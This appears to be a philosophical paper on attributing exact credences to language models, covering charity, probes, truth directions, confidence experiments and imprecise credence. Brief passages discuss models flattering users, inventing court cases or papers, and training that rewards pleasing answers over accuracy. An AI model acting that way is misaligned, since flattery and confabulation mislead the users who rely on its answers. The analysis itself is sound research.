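Say that 1,000 documents in the training text discuss whether Fincher has visited Belgrade. If 900 assert it and 100 deny it, simple counting gives a credence of 0.9. But if 850 of the 900 go back to a single source, they count as one. That leaves 51 independent sources for the visit and 100 against, and

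51 / (51 + 100) ≈ 0.34.

Training a model to predict this text pushes it towards 0.9, because nine in ten documents assert that the visit happened. A charitable interpreter who knows about the copying has a reason to attribute 0.34 instead, unless the model's behaviour shows otherwise.

Even 0.34 depends on treating a share of sources as a probability, and a Bayesian wouldn't do that. If the odds are even at first and each independent source is right with probability *r*, the odds that Fincher visited Belgrade become

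(r / (1 − r))^(51 − 100).

The probability of a visit is 0.12 when *r* is 0.51, but about two in a billion when *r* is 0.6. The same documents support very different credences depending on how reliable the sources are, and the interpreter can't determine how reliable the model thinks they are without attributing more credences to it.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how language models respond to conflicting sources in a prompt. They gave 13 open models (up to 72 billion parameters) pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact concerning a fictional entity, such as a person or building. The models had to choose between the two versions, which were equally plausible. Eleven preferred information from government agencies and newspapers to information from private individuals and social media users. But repeating the information from a less credible source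 could reverse the preference.

This suggests that such models often treat copies as additional evidence. An interpreter could still count a model as rational by supposing that it mistakes the copies for independent reports. Asking the model about its sources doesn't always help. When Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, the models stated the opposite preference to the one shown by their choices in 38 of 195 comparisons.

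If a prompt contains two equally plausible claims and no sources, it seems reasonable to give each a credence of 0.5. If a government agency supports one of them, that claim should get more than 0.5, but it is much less clear that it should get 0.70 rather than 0.71.

### Whether evidence supports only one credence

Charity yields an exact number only if the evidence supports exactly one credence. Uniqueness is the view that evidence always supports exactly one attitude to a proposition, and permissivism is the view that it sometimes allows several. Even if uniqueness is true, charity might not yield an exact number, because the one attitude the evidence supports might be imprecise.

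Roger White (2005) defended uniqueness by arguing that permissivism would make belief arbitrary. If the evidence allowed someone to believe either that a defendant is guilty or that he is innocent, she might as well take a pill that gives her one of the beliefs at random. Other defenders point out that when we learn that a sensible person with the same evidence believes something, we usually take this as a reason to believe it too. This would be harder to justify if the opposite belief were equally sensible.

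Permissivists reply that reasonable people with the same evidence often disagree. One historian may give more weight to a simple explanation and another to one that covers more of the details, without either making a mistake. White's pill also seems less troubling when the difference is small. Choosing at random between guilt and innocence would be absurd, but doing so between 0.70 and 0.71 seems hard to fault.

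In *The Uniqueness thesis*, Tokhadze (2023) defends roughly the view that no evidence could justify both believing a proposition and believing its negation, but the same evidence may permit several credences. If that is right, an interpreter can sometimes use charity to rule out that a model believes Fincher has visited Belgrade, but cannot use it to choose between credences of 0.34 and 0.33.

The dispute matters because someone's credence after seeing evidence depends partly on her prior, the credence she had before seeing it. Suppose Fincher, Coppola, Tarantino or a fourth director made a film, and a document is four times as likely to exist if Fincher made the film as if any of the others did. If the prior treats "Fincher" and "not Fincher" as equally probable, the document raises the credence in Fincher from 0.5 to 0.8. If the prior treats the four directors as equally probable, the credence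 rises from 0.25 to only 0.57. Both priors are ways of being impartial. Stronger evidence brings the resulting credences closer together. With a document that is a thousand times as likely if Fincher made the film, they are 0.999 and 0.997.

Some Bayesians allow any coherent prior. On their view, substantive rationality adds almost nothing to structural rationality, and the interpreter still can't rule out any number from 0 to 1. She can't take the model's prior from the network before training, because an untrained network gives roughly equal probabilities to meaningless sequences of tokens, and these don't express an opinion about films. So she needs a theory of which priors are reasonable, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

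### Errors, flattery and alien reasoning

Language models sometimes invent a court case or a scientific paper and describe it confidently. An interpreter can treat a model's belief in a myth as reasonable but false if the myth was common in the training text, but an invented paper has no such support. The interpreter can attribute either an unreasonable credence of 0.95 that the paper exists, or a low credence together with a desire to give the user something. Charity towards the model's beliefs favours the low credence. But if the model then accepts a bet that risks a lot to win a little on the paper existing, or keeps searching for it after several failures, the interpreter should attribute the unreasonable credence.

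Agreement with the user is harder to interpret, because a user's opinion is often real evidence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 that Fincher directed a film, and the user says Coppola did. If users say this three times as often when Fincher didn't direct the film as when he did, the credence should fall to 0.75. If the model bets as though it had fallen to 0.4, it may be flattering the user or giving the remark too much weight. Or it may be rational and regard the remark as 13.5 times as likely if Fincher didn't direct the film as if he did. *BASIL* (2025) uses a Bayesian framework to separate flattery from reasonable changes of belief, but this still requires a standard for how much the remark should change the model's credence.

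*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gives some support to the explanation that models overweight what users say. When a prompt also contained a contrary claim from an apparently reliable source, models agreed with the source more often. This would not happen if they were only pleasing the user. The paper concludes that flattery about facts is partly a failure of ordinary updating, in which an assertion has more influence than its value as evidence justifies. An interpreter who accepts that explanation concludes that the model's credence really fell, and fell too far. Charity would have led her to attribute a credence of 0.75, but the better-supported interpretation is 0.4.

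Training can reward things other than accuracy, such as giving answers that people like. That kind of training encourages accuracy mainly where people would notice a mistake. Charity is then a better guide to a model's credences about computer code, which people can test by running it, than to its credences about the motives of a medieval king.

A model may also reason successfully in ways that no person would. Suppose it picks out patients using a pattern in their blood tests that doctors have never noticed, and 73% of those patients turn out to be ill. A doctor who asked what she would believe in the model's place might attribute to it a credence of 0.2 that a given patient is ill. The 73% rate shows that she is missing something, but it doesn't give the model's credence for any one patient, who may also belong to a narrower group of whom 60% are ill. Williams says that applying his theory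 to an alien mind would require an account of alien rationality, or an account of rationality that assumed nothing about the thinker's psychology, and that neither is readily available. The same is true of language models to the extent that they reason unlike us.

### Circularity and Wilder's argument

It would be circular to assign a model the credences its evidence supports and then conclude that its credences match its evidence. Similarly, a researcher who replaces a model's incoherent answers with the nearest coherent ones can't cite the result as evidence that the model is coherent.

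Smolin and Wilder note that a single real number can encode any behaviour if there are no limits on how the number relates to the behaviour. For example, the number's binary digits could record whether the model accepted each of a thousand bets. Their method avoids this problem by restricting that relation and testing the number on other outputs. A model can therefore fail the test, and the weaker ones did much worse. Allowing two hidden numbers for each case, or a more flexible relation between belief and action, didn't noticeably improve the predictions. These results give some support to the assumption that one degree of belief guides the strongest models, at least in the settings Smolin and Wilder tested.

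On his Substack, Wilder argues that we cannot avoid using some standard of rationality when we attribute beliefs. Any behaviour makes sense if we attribute bizarre enough beliefs and preferences to the agent, so an attribution is useful only if we base it on what a rational agent ought to believe in the circumstances. A system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, so predictability is not enough to justify attributing them. Wilder accepts that neither people nor language models fully meet such standards.

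This is a good reason to use charity, but it doesn't show that the standard has to be strict enough to give an exact number. The standard that Yamin and colleagues use to test models is deliberately looser. It covers agents who maximise expected utility and agents who dislike ambiguity and choose the action with the best worst-case expected utility over a set of probability functions. An agent of the second kind can meet the standard without having one exact credence. Wilder's argument therefore supports attributing some degree of belief to a model much better than it supports attributing a credence of exactly 0.34.

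Interpretationists can also answer the charge of circularity by noting that charity applies to a subject's attitudes as a whole and that other evidence can outweigh it. As Pautz explains, the correct interpretation on Williams's theory keeps irrationality to a minimum, but Sally may still have some irrational beliefs. Siantonas similarly says that an interpreter may accept one irrational belief to avoid many worse ones elsewhere. So a model can be irrational about copied documents even though charity helped to identify its beliefs.

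To compare whole interpretations, however, the interpreter has to decide how bad each kind of irrationality is. One interpretation might assign the model a credence of 0.34 and some incoherence, and another a credence of 0.40 and too much trust in copies. Without a common scale for these faults, neither interpretation is clearly more charitable.

### When charity warrants an exact number

Charity does sometimes single out a number. Suppose a prompt states that an urn contains 73 red balls and 27 blue ones, that someone has drawn a ball at random, and nothing else about the draw. The model's bets show only that its credence in red is between 0.70 and 0.76. Lewis held that, without other relevant information, a person's credence should match the chance she knows an event to have, and most permissivists would agree in this case. The most charitable credence is then exactly 0.73. For *Fight Club*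 or Belgrade, where no one has stated the chances, an interpreter would need all of the following:

- The model has reasons for belief on the subject, which on Williams's view requires a system that aims at truth there.
- There is a fact about what its evidence is, including how much of the training text counts and which documents are copies.
- That evidence, with a reasonable prior, supports exactly one credence, and the credence is a single number.
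- The model's behaviour fits that number at least as well as any other. If its bets clearly show 0.9, the interpreter can't attribute 0.34 because 0.34 would be wiser.
- No rival interpretation with a different number makes the model equally rational overall.
- There is independent evidence that the model responds to evidence of this kind roughly as it should, for example from predictions of behaviour that the interpreter didn't use in choosing the number.

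## Whether a model's internal workings can settle the number

When a language model's behaviour fits several credences and the principle of charity doesn't favour one of them, an interpreter can still look at how the model works. Lewis allowed this in his thought experiment about Karl, and researchers can actually do it with a language model. They can also change any weight or activation and see what happens to the output.

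Chalmers calls this kind of project computational interpretation. The interpreter works out a network's attitudes from its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with any relevant facts about its environment.

### Thought logging

The project aims at thought logging, which means keeping a running record of a system's attitudes. In Chalmers's sample log, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with a credence of 0.8 that it will win if it moves its queen to f8, adopts that move as a goal and makes it. A complete log may be impossible because each belief arguably brings endless others with it. For example, anyone who believes that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* arguably also believes that either he directed it or it is snowing in Oslo. Chalmers therefore suggests logging only active judgments, or only the attitudes that meet some criterion.

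The 0.8 is just an illustration, but Chalmers does explain what could make an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Most theories appeal to information, use or both. According to the information principle, a state represents what it reliably occurs with, as some neurons represent edges because they fire when an edge is in view. According to the use principle, what a state represents depends on its effect on later processing and behaviour. In 2022, for example, Meng and colleagues edited a middle layer of a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the edit was fragile, since the model did not continue "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

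Chalmers reports that many people believe neither principle is enough by itself. The two could also support different degrees of belief. Suppose a model is in a certain internal state whenever it considers statements of some kind, and 80% of those statements are true. In that state, it will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true. The information principle suggests a credence of 0.8, and the use principle suggests 0.7. An interpretationist would lean towards 0.7 because her attributions have to make sense of behaviour, but she would still have to assume that the model cares only about expected winnings.

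### What a probe measures

Researchers mostly use probes to find out what information activations carry, as Gekhman and colleagues did when they looked for hidden knowledge. To build a probe for truth, a researcher runs many statements through the model, records the activations at one layer and labels each set "true" or "false". She then trains a small classifier to predict the labels. In a simple version, it computes

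P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = w·h + b.

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, *w*·*h* is the weighted sum and *b* is a constant. The probe receives only the activations, not the statement itself. Its weights define what researchers call a truth direction in the space of possible activations, and the output depends on how far the activations lie along that direction.

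If the probe outputs 0.8 for "Fincher directed *Fight Club*", it estimates how likely a statement with those activations is to be true. The model's credence could be quite different. A model might be certain of every statement of some kind but right about only 80% of them, with nothing in its activations to distinguish the errors. A well-calibrated probe would output 0.8 for each of them, although the model's credence in each was 1. A classifier trained on barometer readings could also give rain a probability of 0.8, but a barometer has no credences.

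The output also depends on which statements the researcher trained the probe on. If half of them were true, an output of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. If three-quarters had been true and the statements were otherwise similar, the same activations would have given odds of 12 to 1, or an output of 0.92. A researcher can look up whether a statement is true, but to train a probe on credences instead, she would need an independent record of how confident the model is in each statement, which nobody has.

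### Conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four further conditions for an internal state, which counts as more belief-like the better it meets them. They recommended looking inside models because there was so little behaviour to interpret. Language models at the time did no long-term planning, might have had no preferences and could not spend a reward for accurate forecasts. That is less true of agents that now carry out long tasks, but the conditions don't depend on behaviour being scarce.

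The first is accuracy on subjects where we expect the model to be right. For degrees of belief, this means scoring well on a measure such as the Brier score. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, as Williams's version of charity does, but it is much easier to check whether a claim is true than whether a model trained on most of the internet ought to believe it. Testing on settled facts mainly rewards values near 0 and 1, though, so it is a poor way to check whether an internal state can represent a degree of belief of 0.73. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest adding claims whose truth no model could know, such as that the Milky Way has an even number of stars.

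Coherence requires the values to obey the probability axioms and to cover logical combinations. If a method gives values for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it should also give one for the claim that both are true. It should give the same value to different wordings of the same claim, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup".

Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work on every subject. For degrees of belief, the scale must also be the same, so a position along the truth direction that represents 0.8 for claims about cities should also represent 0.8 for claims about films.

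The use criterion requires the model to rely on the state as one relies on a belief. If a researcher pushes the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model should become less likely to recommend an umbrella for a walk in the rain. With degrees of belief, small pushes should have small effects. Moving the state for Fincher from 0.7 to 0.8 might lead the model to pay 75 cents for a ticket it would otherwise have refused.

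If a state met all these conditions, an interpreter could use it to find an exact number without knowing what the model wants. She could describe a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and measure the activations for the statement that one of the first 700 tickets will win, then one of the first 701, and so on. If the activations for the statement about Fincher fell between those for 729 and 730 tickets, the model's credence would be between 0.729 and 0.730. Savage's theory uses coin tosses in the same way, but requires the interpreter to observe choices. The internal method assumes that the model's confidence about the lottery matches the real chances, and that rewording a statement moves the activations less than adding one ticket does. Above all, it needs uniformity, because it compares a statement about films with statements about lotteries.

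### Whether one signal covers every subject

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones very accurately, but their statements contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the level of guessing. They also found that a method Burns and colleagues had based on coherence was fragile. Many properties other than truth behave coherently, such as being both true and easy to verify.

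*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that the problem with negation depends on the layer. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards, but from layer 4 to layer 10 they systematically got negated statements backwards. They classified both kinds well only in the middle layers. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a finding by Bürger and colleagues that could explain this. Models seem to have one direction that tracks truth in general and another that reverses when a statement is negated, and a probe on an early layer may pick up mainly the second.

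Results also conflict on whether a truth direction carries over from one subject to another. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements did better on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), probes trained on statements about cities, medical treatments or definitions of words generally worked on the other two subjects. But *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), a study of three small models, found that directions carried over between tests of factual recall but not to specialised domains. The directions for those domains were at right angles to one another, so a statement's position along one does not indicate its position along another.

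The lottery method would fail if lotteries and films had different truth directions. Even the favourable results don't show that it would work, because they are evidence of a common direction but not of a common scale. *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, for example, measures how often a true statement scores higher than a false one, and stretching or compressing the scores doesn't change that figure.

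### Whether internal confidence drives answers

There is stronger evidence that models use their confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked four models 1,000 hard multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each model gave its chosen answer. They then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. GPT-4o's earlier confidence predicted its abstentions much better than the difficulty of the questions did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

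To test whether confidence caused the abstentions, they altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They took 25 questions on which it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining and 25 on which it had little preference either way, and subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. On new questions, the model abstained 28.2% of the time when they left its activations alone, 7.0% when they added a multiple of this difference, and 66.5% when they subtracted it.

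So something in the activations controls whether Gemma answers, but it may not be confidence in the answer alone, because the two groups of questions also differed in how probable abstaining was. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67.1% of the effect to probability shifting from abstaining to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in the model's policy about when to abstain. But Gemma always gave the most probable option, so such a shift would almost certainly account for much of the effect.

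Another of their experiments shows why a causal role doesn't fix a number. They told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a threshold, which they varied. When its measured confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 46%. An interpreter could say that GPT-4o had a credence of 0.80 and was much too cautious, or that it had a credence of 0.46 and wasn't too cautious at all. The 80% had also been adjusted, because GPT-4o's original probabilities were too extreme for its accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues recalculated them at a temperature of 4.1. If only two answers had any real chance, an adjusted 0.80 would correspond to an original probability above 0.99. The adjusted figures predicted abstention better than the original ones, which is a reason for an interpretationist to prefer them.

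A model may also have more than one internal degree of confidence in the same answer. The probability of the chosen answer and the confidence the models stated in words correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4, but in all four models each helped to predict abstention even when the other was known. In Gemma, probes on the activations just before the answer explained 58% of the variation in answer probability and 39% of the variation in stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both measures imperfectly reflect a richer internal state with several dimensions. If that state corresponded to 0.9 on one dimension and 0.6 on another, it would contain no single credence for a thought log to record. An interpreter could weight the two numbers by their effects on abstention, but different weights might better fit the model's bets or web searches.

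In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues traced how reported confidence arises. In Gemma, it forms mainly at the line break after the answer, before the prompt has asked for a rating, and the model retrieves it when it has to give one. When the researchers copied the activations at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the reported confidence fell, and the opposite swap raised it.

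This supports treating a report as evidence of a state that existed before anyone asked about it. But the state is confidence in an answer the model has already given, and changing the activations just before the answer had no effect on the report. The result therefore doesn't show that a model has a credence about Fincher before it answers a question about him. The experiments also confirm that a successful probe doesn't by itself show that the model uses what the probe detects, since probes could detect confidence at points in the text where changing the activations didn't affect the report.

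### Credences as the best explanation

Keeling and Street consider whether we should believe that models have credences because credences best explain what models can do. For instance, a model can find its way around a simulated environment with commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout. Perhaps it can do this because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. Many philosophers of science argue for unobservable entities in the same way, saying that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if those entities didn't exist.

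Keeling and Street think the argument is too quick, because the model might succeed by using statistical patterns in language about space. Probes offer some support by showing that activations carry information about truth. But if a model tended to want things that happened to be true, a probe could predict truth from its desires. And even if the states are like beliefs, they may not come in degrees. Keeling and Street therefore find the evidence for credences inconclusive.

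The work by Kumaran and colleagues answers part of this, because the signals they found come in degrees and affect what a model does. A desire about the subject of a question seems unlikely to explain why the model declines to answer it. But these experiments concern a model's confidence in its own answers, and a credence function would also have to cover claims the model has never considered and combinations of propositions. A rough degree of confidence, compared with a rough threshold, would also explain the abstentions as well as exact credences would.

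### More than one accurate log

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that examining a system's internal workings doesn't remove the indeterminacy of interpretation. Several incompatible sets of attitudes may make equally good sense of the system's behaviour and internal organisation together. If so, there is no unique thought log to recover, and the log we get depends on earlier choices about how to interpret the system. It concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or justify stricter constraints on interpretation.

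Suppose a win is worth 1 to Chalmers's chess program and a loss 0, and it can either accept a draw or risk everything on the queen move. Researchers find that it compares two internal quantities, 0.80 for the move and 0.75 for the draw, and chooses the larger. They could record a credence of 0.80 in winning and a value of 0.75 for a draw. But they could also square both quantities and record a credence of 0.64 and a value of about 0.56, and the program's choice would be the same. If the program also had a quantity of 0.20 for the move not winning, they could rule out the squared figures, because 0.64 and 0.04 don't add up to 1. Without such a quantity, they would have no internal reason to prefer 0.80 to 0.64.

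Internal evidence can still rule out interpretations that fit a model's behaviour. For example, if a user's remark changes the model's answer but not an internal state that reliably guides its bets and searches on other occasions, the model is probably flattering the user.

### Belief or acceptance

According to Friedman and Duede, researchers can't tell that an internal state is a belief without studying behaviour in many different settings. They contrast belief with acceptance, which is treating a claim as true for practical purposes without necessarily believing it. A climber may plan as though a rope will hold only half its rated load, even though she is confident it will hold the full load. Acceptances guide action, fit together to some extent and can be about any subject, so they could meet many of the conditions for a belief-like state. Philosophers distinguish the two by changing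 the circumstances. A belief responds to evidence but not to a change in the stakes alone, whereas an acceptance varies with the stakes.

Suppose an internal state represents 0.8 when a model answers a quiz question about a drug, but 0.6 when it advises a patient on the same point with the same evidence. The 0.6 would then look more like caution than a credence. A researcher who tested her probe only on quiz questions would miss this. Friedman and Duede also worry that researchers will find whatever concepts they look for. In the Othello experiments, probes gave very different results when researchers classified squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A probe trained to detect truth might likewise detect what experts widely believe instead.

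This is a convincing objection to using probes alone to identify credences. But Friedman and Duede say only that existing techniques are inadequate "at least currently, if not necessarily", and researchers can also vary the stakes while they record activations. They would still need to know how the model behaves, because a state that had no effect on its choices would be neither a belief nor an acceptance.

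### Interpretation or representation

Friedman and Duede call the rival view representationalist. It holds that a model has a belief if it has an internal state that carries information, has a content and plays a certain role in the system. On this view, if that state represents a probability of 0.8, the model's credence is 0.8, whether or not the best interpretation of its behaviour would assign that number. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that their uniformity condition goes against the spirit of theories on which belief requires no internal representation. They defend it on the practical ground that a researcher can't make much use of a representation if she doesn't know where to look for it when the subject changes.

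Interpretationists and representationalists often assign the same credence. Suppose one model stores 0.80 for Fincher and acts on that figure, while another stores 0.70 but always adds 0.10 before it acts. The models behave identically, so an interpretationist who considers only behaviour assigns both a credence of 0.80. So does a representationalist who relies on the use principle, because the second model uses its 0.70 exactly as the first uses its 0.80. A representationalist who relies on information might disagree if 70% of the statements for which the second model stores 0.70 are true. She could say that its credence is 0.70 and that it acts with too much confidence.

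There are positions in between. On Williams's theory, for example, internal facts help determine what evidence a subject has, but her credences still depend on the best interpretation. Lewis's interpreter could also use the stored figures to choose between interpretations that fit a model's behaviour equally well. But if she rejects an interpretation that makes better sense of the model as a whole because it conflicts with the stored 0.70, she has given up interpretationism for a theory of representation.

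## Ranges instead of exact numbers

Suppose an interpreter has studied a language model's bets, reports and activations, and still has three interpretations that make equally good sense of them all. They give the model credences of 0.62, 0.70 and 0.78 that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. She could draw any of these conclusions:

- The model has an imprecise credence, which runs from 0.62 to 0.78.
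- The model has a precise credence, but it is indeterminate which one.
- The model has a precise credence that nobody can discover.
- The numbers differ only because of the scale, as a temperature has different numbers in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The appeal to scales doesn't work here, because a change of scale like Zynda's preserves every comparison of confidence and these interpretations differ on one. The model is less confident of Fincher than of winning a lottery with a 0.7 chance if its credence is 0.62, and more confident if its credence is 0.78.

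For interpretationists, a credence is whatever the best interpretation assigns. If one interpretation assigns 0.70, another assigns 0.62, and the two would still tie after all possible evidence, nothing could make one number right and the other wrong. Interpretationists therefore find it hard to accept that a model has an exact credence nobody could discover. They can say that researchers haven't found the number yet only if further evidence would favour one interpretation. *Vague Credence* (Lyon 2015) contrasts weighing a marble with weighing a cloud. The marble has an exact mass even if an imperfect device gives only a rough figure for it, whereas the cloud has no exact mass because it has no exact boundary. For an interpretationist, a model whose interpretations would remain tied is like the cloud, because it has no exact credence to measure.

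Interpretationism allows a model to have an imprecise credence, but it also allows the model to have a precise credence while leaving indeterminate which one. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, finds one argument for imprecision compelling, which is that many pairs of probability and utility functions describe a finite agent's dispositions equally accurately. But if a statement about the model is true when every equally accurate interpretation makes it true, then the model has exactly one credence in Fincher, because each interpretation gives it one, even though no particular number is determinately that credence.

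The model's behaviour could favour one of these descriptions. It might pay up to 62 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if Fincher directed the film, sell the ticket only for 78 cents or more, and refuse to trade in between. An imprecise credence would explain this well. If the model always trades, but the price at which it switches from buying to selling moves between 62 and 78 cents with the wording of the offer, it is more natural to say that it is indeterminate which precise credence the model has. Carr cautions that a gap between buying and selling prices indicates imprecision only under certain assumptions, such as that agents with precise credences maximise expected utility. Someone with a credence of exactly 0.70 might set the same two prices because she dislikes gambling.

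### How a set of probability functions works

Carr compares the set to a committee that decides by unanimous vote. The model is more confident than not that Fincher directed the film if every function in the set assigns this a probability above 0.5. The lowest and highest values that the functions assign to a claim are its lower and upper probabilities, here 0.62 and 0.78. For the claim that Fincher did not direct the film, they are 0.22 and 0.38, because each function's values for a claim and its negation add up to 1.

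A model can be determinately more confident in one claim than in another even when neither has an exact probability. Suppose the three functions give "*Fight Club* came out in 1999" probabilities of 0.55, 0.64 and 0.73, in the same order. The two ranges overlap, but every function gives Fincher the higher value, so the model is determinately more confident about the director than about the date. If the functions gave the date 0.73, 0.64 and 0.55 instead, its range would be the same, but the first function would give the date a higher value than Fincher and the other two would not. The model would then not be determinately more confident about either. A list of ranges therefore leaves out information that the set of functions contains.

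The decisions in Smolin and Wilder's study mainly support an ordering of claims by confidence, and an interpreter could choose to attribute only that ordering. If it included lotteries, she would still end up with a range. If a model is more confident of Fincher than of a 0.62 chance, less confident of him than of a 0.78 chance, and undecided about the chances in between, it effectively has a credence range of 0.62 to 0.78.

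When new evidence arrives, Bayes' rule updates each function separately. For example, after the model reads a film credit that is four times as likely if Fincher directed the film as if he didn't, probabilities of 0.62, 0.70 and 0.78 become 0.87, 0.90 and 0.93, so the range shrinks from 16 points to about 7.

### Carr's case for exact credences

Some philosophers hold that certain evidence makes an exact credence irrational. Elga quotes James Joyce's view, in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, that imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence". In Elga's example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to see why anyone should be 0.44 confident rather than 0.78 confident that the next object will be toothpaste.

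Carr objects that the exact endpoints of a range are as hard to justify as an exact number. It is hard to see why a person's credence should run from 0.2 to 0.8 and not from 0.2 to 0.80001. One could make the endpoints less sharp by giving less weight to the credence functions near the edges of the set. But Carr thinks that a rational person's credences about which credences the evidence supports already do this. On this view, someone can have a credence of exactly 0.70 in a claim and be very unsure whether 0.70 is the reasonable credence to have.

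Carr also answers the complaint that an exact credence implies more knowledge than the subject has. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias may have a credence of 0.5 in heads without believing that the chance of heads is 0.5. Her ignorance shows in how easily new evidence changes her credence. If she considers every bias equally likely, three heads in a row raise her credence in another head to 0.8, while someone who knows that the coin is fair stays at 0.5. A researcher could give a language model both problems. If its bets started at 0.5 in each and then diverged in this way, exact credences about heads and the coin's bias would explain them, and a range would add nothing to the explanation.

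This is a good argument that thin evidence doesn't force an interpreter to attribute a range. But Carr's claim is about what rationality requires, and she allows that imprecise credences may describe actual people better. Her argument gives no reason to choose 0.70 over 0.62 when a model's behaviour fits both equally well.

Carr imagines promising someone £100 if he wears neon yellow trousers to his lecture, and he arrives in trousers whose colour is a borderline case. It may be indeterminate whether she owes him the money, but she has no duty to pay him indeterminately, perhaps by hiding £100 somewhere near him. Likewise, evidence that doesn't settle which credence is reasonable may still require a precise one. So if a model's evidence supports 0.62, 0.70 and 0.78 equally well, an interpreter can't conclude from the principle of charity alone that the model's credence is imprecise.

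### Vague credence

Lyon also distrusts exact endpoints, but he concludes that numbers, ranges and weighted sets are all imperfect models of credences, which are often vague. He quotes David Christensen's comparison with Lake Champlain, which has no exact northernmost point. Giving two latitudes for its ends is still much more accurate than giving one latitude for the whole lake.

Lyon represents his own credence that it will rain with a curve that peaks at 0.8. The number 0.8 summarises the curve's location, and the range 0.55 to 0.95 summarises its spread. He denies that the curve represents uncertainty about which exact credence he has or should have. Carr, however, would treat the weights in any such curve as credences about what the evidence supports.

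To find out whether location and spread carry different information, Lyon asked 350 people 30 questions about future events. For each event, they gave a lower probability *l*, an upper probability *u* and a best guess *b*. He then averaged the best guesses, giving more weight to people with narrower ranges:

C = Σ b·(1 − (u − l)) / Σ (1 − (u − l)).

If Ann guesses 0.9 with a range of 0.85 to 0.95, and Bob guesses 0.5 with a range of 0.2 to 0.8, the weighted average is 0.78, while the simple average is 0.70. The weighting improved the group's Brier scores by 7.6% on average. Using the midpoints of the ranges instead of the best guesses, with the same weights, improved them by only 4.8%. So the best guesses and the ranges each contained information that the other lacked. This doesn't show that people's credences are vague, though, because someone with a precise credence might also give a wider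 range when she trusted her credence less.

Lyon's account fits a language model whose switching point changes with the wording. An interpreter can say that the model's credence in Fincher is located around 0.70 and spread over roughly 0.62 to 0.78, without drawing a sharp line between 0.61 and 0.62.

### Eliciting and building ranges

Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, asked models for ranges directly. They prompted each model for the smallest plausible probability of each answer and the largest defensible one. A program repeats the request if the lower probabilities add up to more than 1. Their measure of imprecision is 1 minus the sum of the lower probabilities, so lower probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for three answers give 0.2.

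In one experiment, GPT-5-mini had to infer a rule for scrambling words from examples. As it saw more examples, its error rate fell and the ranges it gave narrowed, but the uncertainty it reported as a single figure stayed high. On exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranges separated right from wrong answers better than its single figures did (0.79 against 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing), but GPT-5's ranges were hardly any better than its single figures (0.862 against 0.859).

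Another of their results matters more to interpretationists. The model's own choice matched the answer with the highest lower probability more often than it matched the answer with the highest single probability. This is some evidence that the ranges help explain what models do. But the endpoints are still reports, so "0.62 to 0.78" needs interpreting just as much as "0.70" does.

In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) built ranges from several versions of a model. They trained five adapters for each of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a network whose own weights stay fixed. The adapters differed in their training settings and in which resampled examples they were trained on. An answer's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest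 that any of the five versions gives it. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every alternative.

This rule is cautious. If one version gives Fincher 0.40 and Coppola 0.35, and another gives them 0.50 and 0.45, the system won't commit to Fincher even though he is ahead in both, because his lowest value (0.40) is below Coppola's highest (0.45). On multiple-choice questions, the systems committed 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were right. On open-ended questions about a passage, they committed 31% to 48% of the time with the right passage and 4% to 8% with the wrong one.

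### Whose uncertainty a range measures

If a model's switching point really varies between 62 and 78 cents with the wording, more trials won't remove the variation, so the range reflects more than the researcher's ignorance. The model may have an imprecise credence or, if credences belong to conversations, a different precise credence after each wording. The range also depends on which wordings the researcher tried.

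A better test is whether the width of the range predicts what the model does within one conversation. Suppose a model's ranges for two propositions are both centred on 0.70, but one is much wider. If the range describes the model's own state, the model should be more likely to decline bets on the proposition with the wider range, or to search for more information before answering.

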